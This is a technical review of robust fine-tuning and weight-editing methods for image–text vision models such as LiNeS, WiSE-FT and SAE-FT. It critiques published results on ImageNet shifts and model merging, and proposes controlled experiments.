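In the sloping schedule, the first block always keeps half as large a fraction of its update as the last block. The experiment compares this one slope with a flat schedule, each at many overall sizes. It does not test whether a steeper slope, such as one that removes the first block's update entirely, would work better on these datasets.

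Wang and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.5. If they chose it after looking at the five shifted sets, the results would be slightly too favourable. But they used one setting for all 70 models, which leaves far less room for this bias than choosing a separate setting for each model would.

### Results on the five shifted sets

Without interpolation, LiNeS improved the tuned models on both ImageNet and the shifted data, by what Wang and colleagues call "a notable margin". Applying LiNeS before interpolation gave higher shifted accuracy than plain WiSE-FT at a given ImageNet accuracy, on all five shifted sets.

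The paper plots these results as curves without a table of accuracies, so it doesn't give the exact gain. Readers could calculate it, since the models and the LiNeS code are public. The nearest published figures come from the soup experiment, where LiNeS beat the best single factor by 0.15 to 0.30 points on ImageNet. That experiment used averaged models and factors of 1 or more, so it is only weak evidence that the gain from scaling by depth may be small on reference data.

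Wang and colleagues also plotted each of the 70 models separately, with shifted accuracy averaged over the five sets, because an average over all the models can hide differences between them. LiNeS improved on WiSE-FT in both reference and shifted accuracy for most of the models. They call this "universal effectiveness" in the main text, which is too strong for a result that holds for most models. They don't say what the exceptions have in common. Those runs may have used low learning rates and changed the shallow layers so little that shrinking the change had no benefit.

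The best of the 70 models scores more than two points above the average on ImageNet, so it matters which models improved. If LiNeS mainly helps models trained with too high a learning rate, the average curve overstates its value to a user who would discard those models anyway.

The 70 models also share the same pre-trained weights, tuning data and test images, so they are not independent tests. They show that the result does not depend on one lucky training run, but not that it holds for other networks or other data. Wang and colleagues provide a little evidence on other networks by repeating the experiment with one CLIP ViT-B/16 model, tuned with the settings from the WiSE-FT paper. LiNeS again improved both reference and shifted accuracy compared with WiSE-FT.

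### Is it the depth or the smaller update?

LiNeS shrinks the overall update and changes how it is distributed across layers. With a = b = 0.5, blocks keep 75% of their update on average. WiSE-FT with α = 0.75 gives the same average but scales all layers equally.

Scaling the fine-tuning update by the same factor in every layer already improves accuracy. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, α = 0.75 raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 82.6% and average accuracy on the shifted datasets from 53.8% to 59.8%. LiNeS could therefore beat the unedited fine-tuned model by a wide margin even if varying the scaling by depth added nothing.

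Comparing LiNeS with α = 0.75 alone would not settle the question either, because the average factor is only one way to measure the size of an edit. Another is the length of the edited task vector. If nₗ is the length of block l's update and λₗ its LiNeS factor, the flat factor that gives the same total length is

√(Σ λₗ²nₗ² / Σ nₗ²)

With 12 updates of equal length, this is 0.77. If the updates to the last three blocks were twice as long as the others, it would be 0.85, because LiNeS shrinks those blocks least.

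The WiSE-FT curve avoids this problem because it includes every flat factor α between 0 and 1. If the LiNeS curve lies above it everywhere, no α in that range makes the flat edit equally good. Wang and colleagues' comparison with the whole curve is therefore much stronger evidence for layer-wise scaling than their comparison with the unedited model.

Something other than the slope across the 12 blocks might explain the better curve. If the ImageNet experiment used the published code, the tuned classifier kept half of its update while the last block kept all of it, a combination found nowhere on the WiSE-FT curve. This combination could help by making the model less confident, since Lin and colleagues improved WiSE-FT by reducing the tuned model's confidence before averaging.

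A reversed schedule, which scales the first block by 1 and the last by 0.5, would be another useful control. It did worse than LiNeS in the forgetting experiment, but Wang and colleagues do not report it for the ImageNet shifts. Without that comparison, the results are stronger evidence for scaling layers differently than for shrinking the shallow ones most.

### An independent test with merged models

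No independent group appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment. The closest test is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*. They merged CLIP ViT-B/32 models tuned on the same eight tasks as in the forgetting experiment. They then measured the merged network's accuracy on those tasks and on 13 datasets that none of the models had trained on, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and images of flowers, food, pets and tissue slides.

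To compare methods for single tuned models, they applied each method to the eight models and then merged the results by task arithmetic, θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ₈). They chose λ from a grid between 0.1 and 1, except for the plain task arithmetic baseline, which used λ = 0.3. They set α to 0.5 for WiSE-FT, and for Model Stock they tuned a second model per task with a different random seed. The last column below gives the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2PQ/(P + Q), which is low if either accuracy is low.

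| ViT-B/32, accuracy (%) | Eight tuned tasks | 13 unseen datasets | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.0 | 61.5 | 53.9 |
| Average of the eight models' weights | 65.8 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 | 51.3 | 58.9 |
| WiSE-FT, then task arithmetic | 70.5 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| Model Stock, then task arithmetic | 72.0 | 58.7 | 64.7 |
| LiNeS, then task arithmetic | 74.1 | 58.0 | 65.1 |
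| LwPTV with task arithmetic | 72.8 | 60.9 | 66.3 |

LiNeS beat WiSE-FT by 3.6 points on the tuned tasks and 2.6 on the unseen datasets. It used half as many training runs as Model Stock and beat it on the tuned tasks, but was slightly worse on the unseen datasets.

The WiSE-FT row shows the result of halving every task vector and then multiplying their sum by λ, which is the same as task arithmetic with a factor of λ/2. It is therefore another flat scaling, and its advantage over plain task arithmetic comes from using a different factor. Averaging the eight models' weights is also a flat scaling, with a factor of 1/8 (0.125). The WiSE-FT row's accuracy on the unseen datasets lies between the results for 0.125 and 0.3, so the row's total factor was probably 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25.

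The table thus contains three flat scalings, so the same control as before is possible. The best of them reaches 70.5% on the tuned tasks, and LiNeS beats it on both measures. A straight line between the weight average and the WiSE-FT row gives about 68% on the tuned tasks at LiNeS's accuracy on the unseen datasets, compared with 74.1% for LiNeS. The true curve for flat factors may bend above this line, but probably not by six points.

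A smaller update probably doesn't explain the gain over plain task arithmetic either. In Wang and colleagues' own eight-task merge, the factors had a mean of 0.275 and accuracy was 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same score, so their settings were probably similar. A mean of 0.275 is close to the baseline's 0.3, yet accuracy was five points higher on the tuned tasks and 6.7 points higher on the unseen datasets.

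Their own method, LwPTV, chooses layers by comparing tasks and ignores depth. For layer l of task k, it computes the score

s = average over the layer's weights of |τₖ⁽ˡ⁾ − τ̄⁽ˡ⁾|

where τ̄ is the mean of the eight task vectors. A low score means that the task changed this layer in much the same way as the others did, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the change is redundant. Each task marks the 70% of its layers with the lowest scores, and a layer returns to its pre-trained weights if all eight tasks have marked it.

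LwPTV was 2.9 points better than LiNeS on the unseen datasets but 1.3 points worse on the tuned tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that LiNeS needs validation data to set its factors, while a pruning ratio of 0.7 works for LwPTV in all their experiments. But they also reported accuracy on the tuned tasks and unseen datasets for other ratios, so it is unclear whether the test results influenced their choice of 0.7. Either way, depth is not the only useful guide to which updates to remove.

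### Why merging is a different test

LiNeS probably improves accuracy here partly by reducing interference between the eight updates, which would help explain why accuracy rose even on the tuned tasks. A single model tuned on ImageNet cannot gain in this way.

The unseen datasets also have new labels, and the pre-trained network does better than every merged network on most of them. This makes the test more like the forgetting experiment than the ImageNet shifts.

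Results on individual datasets show how much this varies:

| Accuracy (%) | Pre-trained | Task arithmetic | LiNeS, then task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 76.3 | 84.4 |
| Flowers102 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| EMNIST | 17.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| KMNIST | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and the flowers dataset, LiNeS recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. EMNIST consists of handwritten digits, so the models had learned something relevant from two of the eight tasks, and LiNeS kept that gain. KMNIST has ten classes of Japanese characters, and all three models score at about chance level on it. The average over 13 datasets therefore combines recovered accuracy, gains from related tasks and chance-level scores.

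The study makes it more plausible that layer depth matters when fine-tuning has damaged general features. It does not estimate how much LiNeS would help on sketches or ObjectNet after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### New places, larger networks and stronger baselines

Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment does not include datasets with a geographic shift, such as FMoW or iWildCam. Their eight tasks include satellite and aerial images, but the test images come from the same distributions as the tuning images.

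The result is hard to predict from WiSE-FT because the evidence conflicts. Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points at new wildlife sites with α = 0.5. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also used a coefficient of 0.5, which improved every baseline on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made the same baselines worse on iWildCam. The paper attributes the drop to CLIP's poor zero-shot accuracy on iWildCam, but zero-shot accuracy was also low in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment. Different captions, networks or tuning runs may explain the disagreement.

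LiNeS shrinks the shallow updates, which could help or hurt at a new site. It would remove something useful if those updates adapted the network to night-time photographs, which a new site would also contain, but it should help if they adapted the network to the backgrounds at the old sites.

The ImageNet tests used no network larger than ViT-B/16. In Wang and colleagues' merging tests, LiNeS improved task arithmetic on eight tasks by 2.5 points for ViT-L/14, compared with 4.5 for ViT-B/32. The gain may be smaller partly because larger networks lose less accuracy on other datasets when tuned. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning on a single task lowered accuracy on the 13 unseen datasets by an average of 11.8 points for ViT-B/32, 2.1 for ViT-L/14 and 2.2 for ViT-H/14. Adding LwPTV to task arithmetic improved results by 9.6 points for ViT-B/32 and by 1.6 for each of the two larger networks.

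The same may not be true of the ImageNet shifts. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, full tuning lowered average shifted accuracy by 4.3 points for ViT-B/16 and by 4.8 for the larger ViT-L/14@336px, so the larger model had at least as much accuracy to recover. Onda and colleagues later tuned six pre-trained models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. However, they tested interpolation only on the model tuned on birds, using the same factor for every layer.

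Wang and colleagues compared LiNeS with freezing blocks and with lowering the learning rate for shallow layers, but only on control tasks. Morelli and colleagues compared several robust fine-tuning methods on four of the five ImageNet shifts, but did not include LiNeS. No one seems to have tested LiNeS and a strong robust fine-tuning method on these shifts under the same conditions.

Other layer-wise rules are missing too. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a benchmark for models of molecules, introduces a version of WiSE-FT with a separate coefficient for each layer. LiNeS is the special case in which the coefficients change linearly from block to block. *RoFt-Mol* can set each layer's coefficient by gradient descent on the validation loss. If the validation data come from the reference distribution, this could favour large coefficients for the same reason that choosing a single α on such data does.

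### A protocol for filling the gaps

Repeating the ImageNet experiment with better controls would take the least compute. For each fine-tuned model, a tester would build five base edits, multiply each by 20 values of α from 0.05 to 1, and measure accuracy on ImageNet and each shifted dataset.

| Factors for the blocks | Factor for all other weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 1 | Plain WiSE-FT |
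| 0.5 rising to 1 | 0.5 | LiNeS, as in the published code |
| 0.5 rising to 1 | 0.75 | LiNeS with a less reduced classifier |
| 0.75 throughout | 0.5 | A reduced classifier without any slope |
| 1 falling to 0.5 | 0.5 | The reversed slope |

If the fourth edit does as well as the second, the classifier probably explains the gain. If the fifth edit does as well as the second, the direction of the slope doesn't matter. Applying the edits to ten of the 70 public models produces 1,000 edited networks and requires no training.

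The tester should compare the curves at equal reference accuracy. For a given ImageNet accuracy x, the gain is

G(x) = shifted accuracy of LiNeS at x − shifted accuracy of WiSE-FT at x

ImageNet accuracy often rises and then falls along a curve, so two values of α can give the same accuracy x. The relevant value is the one with higher accuracy on the shifted datasets. Reporting G for every model, alongside its accuracy before editing, would show whether LiNeS also helps well-tuned models.

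Judging a small accuracy gain between two models requires a paired error estimate. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of 10,000 test images, the standard error of a small difference between them is about √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Testing more fine-tuned models on the same images does not remove this error, because anything unusual about those images affects all the models' results.

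Comparing single recommended settings also requires a rule for choosing α, fixed in advance. One fair pair is α = 0.5 for WiSE-FT and α = 0.67 after LiNeS, since the average block then keeps half of its update in both. *StarFT* (2025), which presents another robust fine-tuning method, instead picks the α with the best reference accuracy from 11 values. For plain WiSE-FT on ViT-B/16, accuracy under shift is 2.4 points lower with that rule than with α = 0.5. Using one rule for LiNeS and the other for WiSE-FT could therefore produce a difference unrelated to depth.

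Filling the remaining gaps requires training. A reasonable minimum would be 18 ordinary fine-tuning runs, three for each of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on each of ImageNet, FMoW and iWildCam. On iWildCam, the tester should build the pre-trained classifier from at least two sets of captions, because a poor starting classifier may be why interpolation failed in one of the earlier studies. *StarFT* reports a zero-shot reference accuracy of only 8.70% on that dataset.

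The robust fine-tuning baselines would be SPD, FLYP, SAE-FT and a run with lower learning rates for shallow layers, all trained on the same data. The run with lower learning rates is the most direct competitor to LiNeS because it limits the same shallow-layer updates during training. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, and its models should appear as separate points on the same plots as the LiNeS and WiSE-FT curves.

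## Comparing and combining the two approaches

Robust fine-tuning and post-hoc weight methods serve the same users, but few experiments have compared them under the same conditions. Most published tables compare a new method's results with numbers from earlier papers. Across those papers, the results for ordinary fine-tuning differ by more than the results for the best methods do.

### What has to be equal

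A fair comparison starts every method from the same pre-trained model and classifier, and fine-tunes on the same images with the same augmentation. Each training method needs several runs with different seeds, and the post-hoc method should edit several ordinary fine-tuning runs that used a well-chosen learning rate. If those ordinary runs are poor, WiSE-FT and LiNeS are at a disadvantage unrelated to the edit.

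The search budget is harder to equalise. A new penalty strength requires a new training run, while a new α requires only a pass over some held-out images. Morelli and colleagues needed 56 minutes on one A100 GPU to store ViT-B/16 features for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. At that rate, testing one edit on 10,000 images takes about 26 seconds. An ordinary tuning run took 18 hours, about as long as 2,500 such tests. If each method had 20 tries, the training methods would use far more compute, while with equal compute the post-hoc methods could try far more settings. Testers can address this by reporting each method's accuracy at several budgets.

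Each method should also contribute a curve. WiSE-FT produces one as α varies, and a penalty produces one as its strength varies.

### LiNeS against slower learning in shallow layers

Wang and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They repeated the eight-task experiment with four restrictions on training, two that lower the learning rate for shallow blocks and two that freeze blocks completely. The last column gives the share of the 10.3-point loss on control tasks that each method recovers.

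| ViT-B/32, accuracy (%) | Tuned task | Control tasks | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.3 | 48.3 | |
| Ordinary tuning | 90.5 | 38.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary tuning, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 | 97 |
| Learning rate rising linearly from zero to its maximum | 90.7 | 46.9 | 86 |
| Learning rate halved with each block down from the last | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78 |
| First half of the blocks frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 | 85 |
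| All blocks frozen except the last | 85.6 | 46.6 | 83 |

Training with a linear schedule recovers most of the control accuracy that LiNeS recovers, and the resulting model is 0.4 points better on the tuned task. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that LiNeS restores more control accuracy than the training methods, but their conclusion omits the difference on the tuned task. Their selection formula, w · M_target + M_control, can weigh the two accuracies against each other. LiNeS scores higher with w = 2, the value they used. On these averages, the two methods tie when w is about 5, and the linear schedule scores higher above that.

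LiNeS also had a tuning advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose its setting γ separately for each model but describe no such search for the training runs. In those runs, the linear schedule always started from zero and the other schedule always halved the learning rate. Tuning the first block's learning rate in the same way as γ might close part of the 1.1-point gap on control tasks. The paper does not report how these results vary across seeds either.

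Halving the learning rate with each block from the top down severely restricts training. In a 12-block network, the sixth block learns at 1.6% of the full rate, so the lower half is almost frozen and the blocks above it are slow too. This may be why performance on the tuned task drops more than when half of the blocks are frozen and the rest train at the full rate.

Changing fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting. Tuning only the last block lowers the score on the tuned task by 4.9 points and still causes slightly more forgetting than tuning the upper six blocks. The extra forgetting may occur because a single block has to change more when it is the only one tuned.

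### Published results on the ImageNet shifts

Morelli and colleagues also provide the broadest recent comparison on shifted images of familiar classes. Their results for ViT-L/14 include *StarFT*, which adds a term to FLYP's loss. The term keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the pre-trained model's on captions that mention spurious features supplied by a language model, such as a typical background.

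| ViT-L/14, accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary tuning | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.1 | 75.8 |
| FLYP | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| CAR-FT | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| CaRot | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| *StarFT* | 86.4 | 76.2 |
| SAE-FT | 86.5 | 76.0 |

(The four sets are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A.)

WiSE-FT, the oldest method in the table, is within half a point of the best result under shift. FLYP and CAR-FT are three to four points worse than WiSE-FT under shift and hardly better on ImageNet. CaRot scores 0.9 points higher than WiSE-FT on ImageNet and 0.2 lower under shift. Only StarFT and SAE-FT beat WiSE-FT on both measures, by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

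It is hard to tell whether such margins exceed the variation between seeds, because Morelli and colleagues report a spread only for SAE-FT. Over three runs, the standard deviation of its shifted average was below 0.05 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.1 on ViT-B/16. If the other methods were equally stable, *StarFT*'s lead of 0.4 points over WiSE-FT would be more than chance. But SAE-FT ties its features to those of a fixed network, so its runs probably vary less than those of most methods.

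Chopra and colleagues compared an overlapping set of methods on ViT-B/16. Their average leaves out ImageNet-A, so the last column below gives an average recalculated from their scores on the same four sets.

| ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | ImageNet, Morelli and colleagues | Shifted, Morelli and colleagues | ImageNet, Chopra and colleagues | Shifted, Chopra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 68.3 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
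| Ordinary tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 81.3 | 54.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 82.6 | 60.5 |
| TPGM | | | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| SPD | | | 82.4 | 60.7 |
| *StarFT* | 82.9 | 64.4 | | |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | | |

WiSE-FT beats FLYP under shift in both papers. It also beats TPGM and SPD, which only Chopra and colleagues tested. GRACE, which Chopra and colleagues also designed to resist adversarial images, scores 82.3% on ImageNet and 55.1% on the four sets. The two papers report similar results for the pre-trained model and FLYP, but their results for ordinary fine-tuning differ by 4.6 points under shift.

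### Where the baselines come from

Morelli and colleagues took the rows for ordinary tuning, FLYP, CAR-FT, CaRot and *StarFT* from the *StarFT* paper, and the ViT-B/16 row for WiSE-FT from Wortsman and colleagues. They do not say where the ViT-L/14 row for WiSE-FT comes from. Their tables therefore mostly combine results from different laboratories. Chopra and colleagues say that all their baselines shared the same captions, preprocessing and training schedule, and they mark no row as copied. They do not report how any of the accuracies vary across seeds.

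*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports another ordinary fine-tuning run for ViT-B/16, which scores 80.7% on ImageNet and 53.7% on the same four shifted sets. Across the three papers, ordinary fine-tuning scores are within 0.6 points of each other on ImageNet but range from 53.7% to 59.1% under shift. FLYP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 6.0 points against Chopra and colleagues' baseline and 1.5 points against the one Morelli and colleagues quote. Both gains exceed the 0.2-point difference between SAE-FT and WiSE-FT.

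The WiSE-FT rows differ for another reason, probably the choice of α. Chopra and colleagues used reference data to choose the settings in their fine-tuning experiments, which favours a large α. Their ViT-B/16 row is within 0.2 points of Wortsman and colleagues' results at α = 0.70 on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. In Wortsman and colleagues' results, α = 0.5 gives 2.4 points more than α = 0.70 on the four shifted sets.

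On ViT-B/32, Chopra and colleagues report 70.2% ImageNet accuracy for WiSE-FT, almost five points below their ordinary run, whereas Xiao and colleagues gained 0.7 points at α = 0.5 on the same architecture. A smaller α may explain the difference. Interpolation leaves the weights at α times the tuned model's distance from θ₀, and Chopra and colleagues measured relative distances of 0.08 for WiSE-FT and 0.38 for ordinary tuning. If both figures come from one run, α was 0.08/0.38, or about 0.2.

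That explanation is incomplete, because at such a small α, accuracy on ImageNet-R normally stays near the pre-trained model's or rises above it, but here it fell from 68.8% to 63.8%. TPGM beats this version of WiSE-FT by 3.9 points on ImageNet and 0.6 on the four shifted sets, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with WiSE-FT at a sensible α.

### Curves instead of single points

The published ViT-B/16 results are detailed enough to compare parts of the WiSE-FT and SAE-FT curves. The WiSE-FT rows are averages over four of Wortsman and colleagues' shifted datasets, and the SAE-FT rows come from Morelli and colleagues' test of different penalty strengths.

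| Method | Setting | ImageNet (%) | Four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | α = 0.40 | 80.5 | 64.9 |
| WiSE-FT | α = 0.50 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| WiSE-FT | α = 0.70 | 82.6 | 62.1 |
| SAE-FT | strength 90 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| SAE-FT | strength 70 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| SAE-FT | strength 60 | 83.1 | 64.4 |

The usual comparison is between WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 and SAE-FT at its default strength of 70, which differ by 0.2 points under shift. But SAE-FT is also 1.2 points better on ImageNet. At SAE-FT's ImageNet accuracy of about 82.5%, WiSE-FT is 2.6 points worse on the shifted sets. A user who cares only about shifted data would gain nothing from SAE-FT, since WiSE-FT reaches 64.9% at α = 0.40.

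Part of the 2.6 points may come from the fine-tuning recipe. The model that Wortsman and colleagues averaged had lost more accuracy under distribution shift than the ordinary fine-tuning run that Morelli and colleagues quote, and averaging a better model might give a better curve.

A test on a newer image–text model, SigLIP2, avoids most of this problem. Morelli and colleagues report ordinary tuning, WiSE-FT and SAE-FT side by side and chose the best setting for each of the two robust methods:

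| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 78.5 | 71.3 | 91.7 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary tuning | 82.8 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 60.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 84.8 | 76.5 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 56.2 | 72.8 |
| SAE-FT | 85.3 | 77.1 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 56.2 | 73.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost 11.3 points under shift. SAE-FT and weight averaging both recovered that loss and gained one point more. SAE-FT leads averaging by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift, but no spread over seeds is reported. On this evidence, a good penalty on features works slightly better than averaging, mainly on ImageNet.

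The two approaches reach similar accuracy with rather different features. On ViT-B/16, feature similarity to the pre-trained model is 0.83 for WiSE-FT, 0.99 for SAE-FT and 1.00 for the plain squared penalty, compared with 0.40 for ordinary fine-tuning. Evidently, a model can be robust on these test sets without keeping its original features exactly.

### New places and other tasks

At new wildlife sites, averaging looks much worse than training in Morelli and colleagues' results:

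| ViT-B/16, score (%) | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, reference | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| *StarFT* | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |

The best α was 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW. On iWildCam, however, WiSE-FT with the best α scores lower than ordinary tuning at both old and new sites. This cannot happen if both rows use the same tuned model and the search includes α = 1, which is the tuned model itself. Morelli and colleagues probably averaged a weaker model than the one behind the quoted row for ordinary tuning, so the table doesn't show that averaging did any harm.

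The two WiSE-FT rows can still be compared with each other. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 lost 2.3 points at new wildlife sites, although Wortsman and colleagues found α = 0.5 almost optimal there with a larger network. Their pre-trained model scored 15.5% at new sites, compared with 11.0% here. When the pre-trained model is this weak, α = 0.5 is a risky default, and a user should also test values close to 1.

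The methods also differ in how much the model forgets from pre-training. Morelli and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 models tuned on ImageNet against four other sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10), using classifiers built from captions. The pre-trained model averaged 86.7%, ordinary tuning 83.1% and WiSE-FT 86.5%. *StarFT* (87.3%) and the two feature penalties, SAE-FT and the squared penalty (both 87.8%), scored slightly higher than the pre-trained model.

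Chopra and colleagues ran a similar test on eight datasets with ViT-B/32. WiSE-FT did best among the methods without adversarial training, at 60.4%. The pre-trained model scored 59.3%, TPGM 58.2% and SPD 58.0%. FLYP fell to 54.4%, and its accuracy on car models dropped from 51.5% to 33.7%. Tuning the text network on ImageNet captions may have damaged its representation of names missing from those captions.

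Their ViT-B/16 results suggest the opposite. Ordinary tuning on ImageNet appears to raise the average on the eight datasets from 64.9% to 71.5%, and the score on Caltech-101 rises by 1.7 points. Morelli and colleagues report a 3.9-point fall on Caltech-101 for the same architecture. The two results can't both be typical of ordinary tuning, and the fall fits better with the rest of the evidence on forgetting.

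### Averaging after robust fine-tuning

How much WiSE-FT or LiNeS adds after robust fine-tuning depends on what the training has already preserved.

Averaging worked well after BANG, which makes the tuned model less confident. BANG doesn't use the pre-trained model as a reference during training, so averaging with that model adds information that training didn't use.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise complicated predictions, also without comparing the model with θ₀. This suggests, though only by analogy, that averaging could help there too.

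FLYP also loses some of the pre trained model's accuracy under distribution shift. On ViT-L/14, it scores 83.8% on ImageNet-R and 68.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 87.9% and 70.8% before fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the two models could recover some of this loss. In their conclusion, Goyal and colleagues suggest combining FLYP with other techniques, such as updating only selected parameters.

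Averaging a FLYP model takes more care than usual because FLYP also changes the text network. For each α, the user has to average the image weights, the text weights and the temperature, then run the class captions through the averaged text network to build the classifier. With 80 caption templates for each of 1,000 classes, this means processing 80,000 captions per value of α. Averaging only the image weights would pair a partly restored image network with a fully tuned text network, and their features might no longer match.

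LiNeS probably overlaps more with training that slows learning in the shallow layers. Both limit the updates to those layers, so applying LiNeS after such training could remove too much of the updates. Anyone combining them should also try values of γ close to 1, where LiNeS changes little.

### When averaging stopped helping

Xiao and colleagues found a case where averaging brought almost no benefit. Their training method targets shortcuts such as recognising a butterfly by the flower beneath it. It works in three steps:

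1. Find the patches of a training image that contribute most to its label, usually those showing the object.
2. Cover these patches with patches from another image in the batch.
3. Add to the cross-entropy on the original image 30 times the mean squared difference between the tuned and pre-trained features of the altered image.

When the butterfly is covered, a model that relies on the flower may still produce butterfly features, while the pre-trained model should not, so the penalty discourages this shortcut. The method doesn't need the altered image's correct label, which may be meaningless once the object is covered.

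| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, five shifted sets | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 | 80.7 | 52.8 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.6 | | |
| Same penalty, unaltered images | 76.9 | 51.3 | | |
| Masked images, patches from one image | 77.5 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 63.3 |
| Masked images, patches from several images | 77.9 | 52.6 | 82.5 | 62.3 |

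Xiao and colleagues average their own results over three seeds. They ran WiSE-FT themselves on ViT-B/32, so that comparison is cleaner than the one on ViT-B/16, where the WiSE-FT row matches the figures published by Wortsman and colleagues. The soup has an advantage on ImageNet because it combines many runs, some with strong augmentation. On ViT-B/32, the penalty without masking provides 7.1 of the 8.9 points gained under shift. This fits the later finding that limiting changes to image features recovers most of the robustness.

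On ViT-B/32, masking beat WiSE-FT by 1.7 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, while WiSE-FT was ahead by 0.5 points on ImageNet-R and 0.2 on ImageNet Sketch. Because the two methods had different strengths, Xiao and colleagues expected a gain from averaging the masked model with θ₀. However, accuracy on the shifted datasets improved only when α was close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy then fell. At α = 0.5, which is usually near-optimal after ordinary fine-tuning, the averaged model did not beat the masked model on both measures.

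They suggest that masked training moved the weights out of the low-error region that ordinary fine-tuned models share with θ₀. This is possible because the penalty restricts features but leaves the weights free to move. However, the penalty also ties the tuned model to the pre-trained one, so a simpler explanation may be that the two make more of the same mistakes, which leaves averaging less to correct.

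Accuracy halfway along the line, at α = 0.5, could help to separate these explanations. Choosing between the pre-trained and masked ViT-B/32 models at random for each image would give about 70.5% on ImageNet and 50.9% under shift. If the averaged model scored well below 70.5% on ImageNet, its weights would probably have left the shared region. If it scored above 70.5%, averaging would still work in the ordinary sense but add little. Xiao and colleagues give these results only as curves and do not report this check.

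SAE-FT and the squared penalty also tie the image features to θ₀, so averaging may add little after them. For such models, α = 1 is a sensible default, and another value is justified only if it improves results on the validation data.

Xiao and colleagues also tried combining the methods during training. They used the averaged model from an ordinary run, with α = 0.5, as a second teacher and trained the new model to match its predictions. Adding this teacher to masked training slightly improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. It helped ordinary tuning much more, but the result was still worse than masked training alone. This combination works even if the new model's weights have left the shared region, since it never averages them, but it requires an ordinary training run before the robust one.

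### What each approach costs

The compute time estimates below are for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with one A100, based on the times from Morelli and colleagues. The estimates assume one seed per setting and 10,000 held-out images per test.

| Approach | Training runs | Training (GPU-hours) | Settings tested | Testing (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT on an existing model | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0.15 |
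| LiNeS on an existing model, ten values each of a and b | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary tuning, then WiSE-FT | 1 | 18 | 21 | 0.15 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 37 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squared feature penalty or SAE-FT, six strengths | 6 | about 110 | 6 | 0.04 |

Most of the compute for a feature penalty goes into searching for its strength. A user who trusts a published strength needs only one training run, as with WiSE-FT. Reusing a published strength is reasonable for a similar model and dataset but risky elsewhere, as CaRot's poor results on satellite images suggest. A published α for WiSE-FT may also transfer poorly, but correcting it takes seconds.

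Memory matters less. Ordinary fine-tuning needed 6.4 GB of GPU memory, the squared penalty needed 7.0 GB, and SAE-FT needed 20 MB more than the squared penalty. SAE-FT also stores 2.5 GB of image features on disk while it trains the autoencoder. Editing weights needs no training memory. An image network with 86 million 32-bit weights takes about 0.34 GB, so θ₀, θ₁ and the edited copy fit in about 1 GB of system memory.

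### Three users

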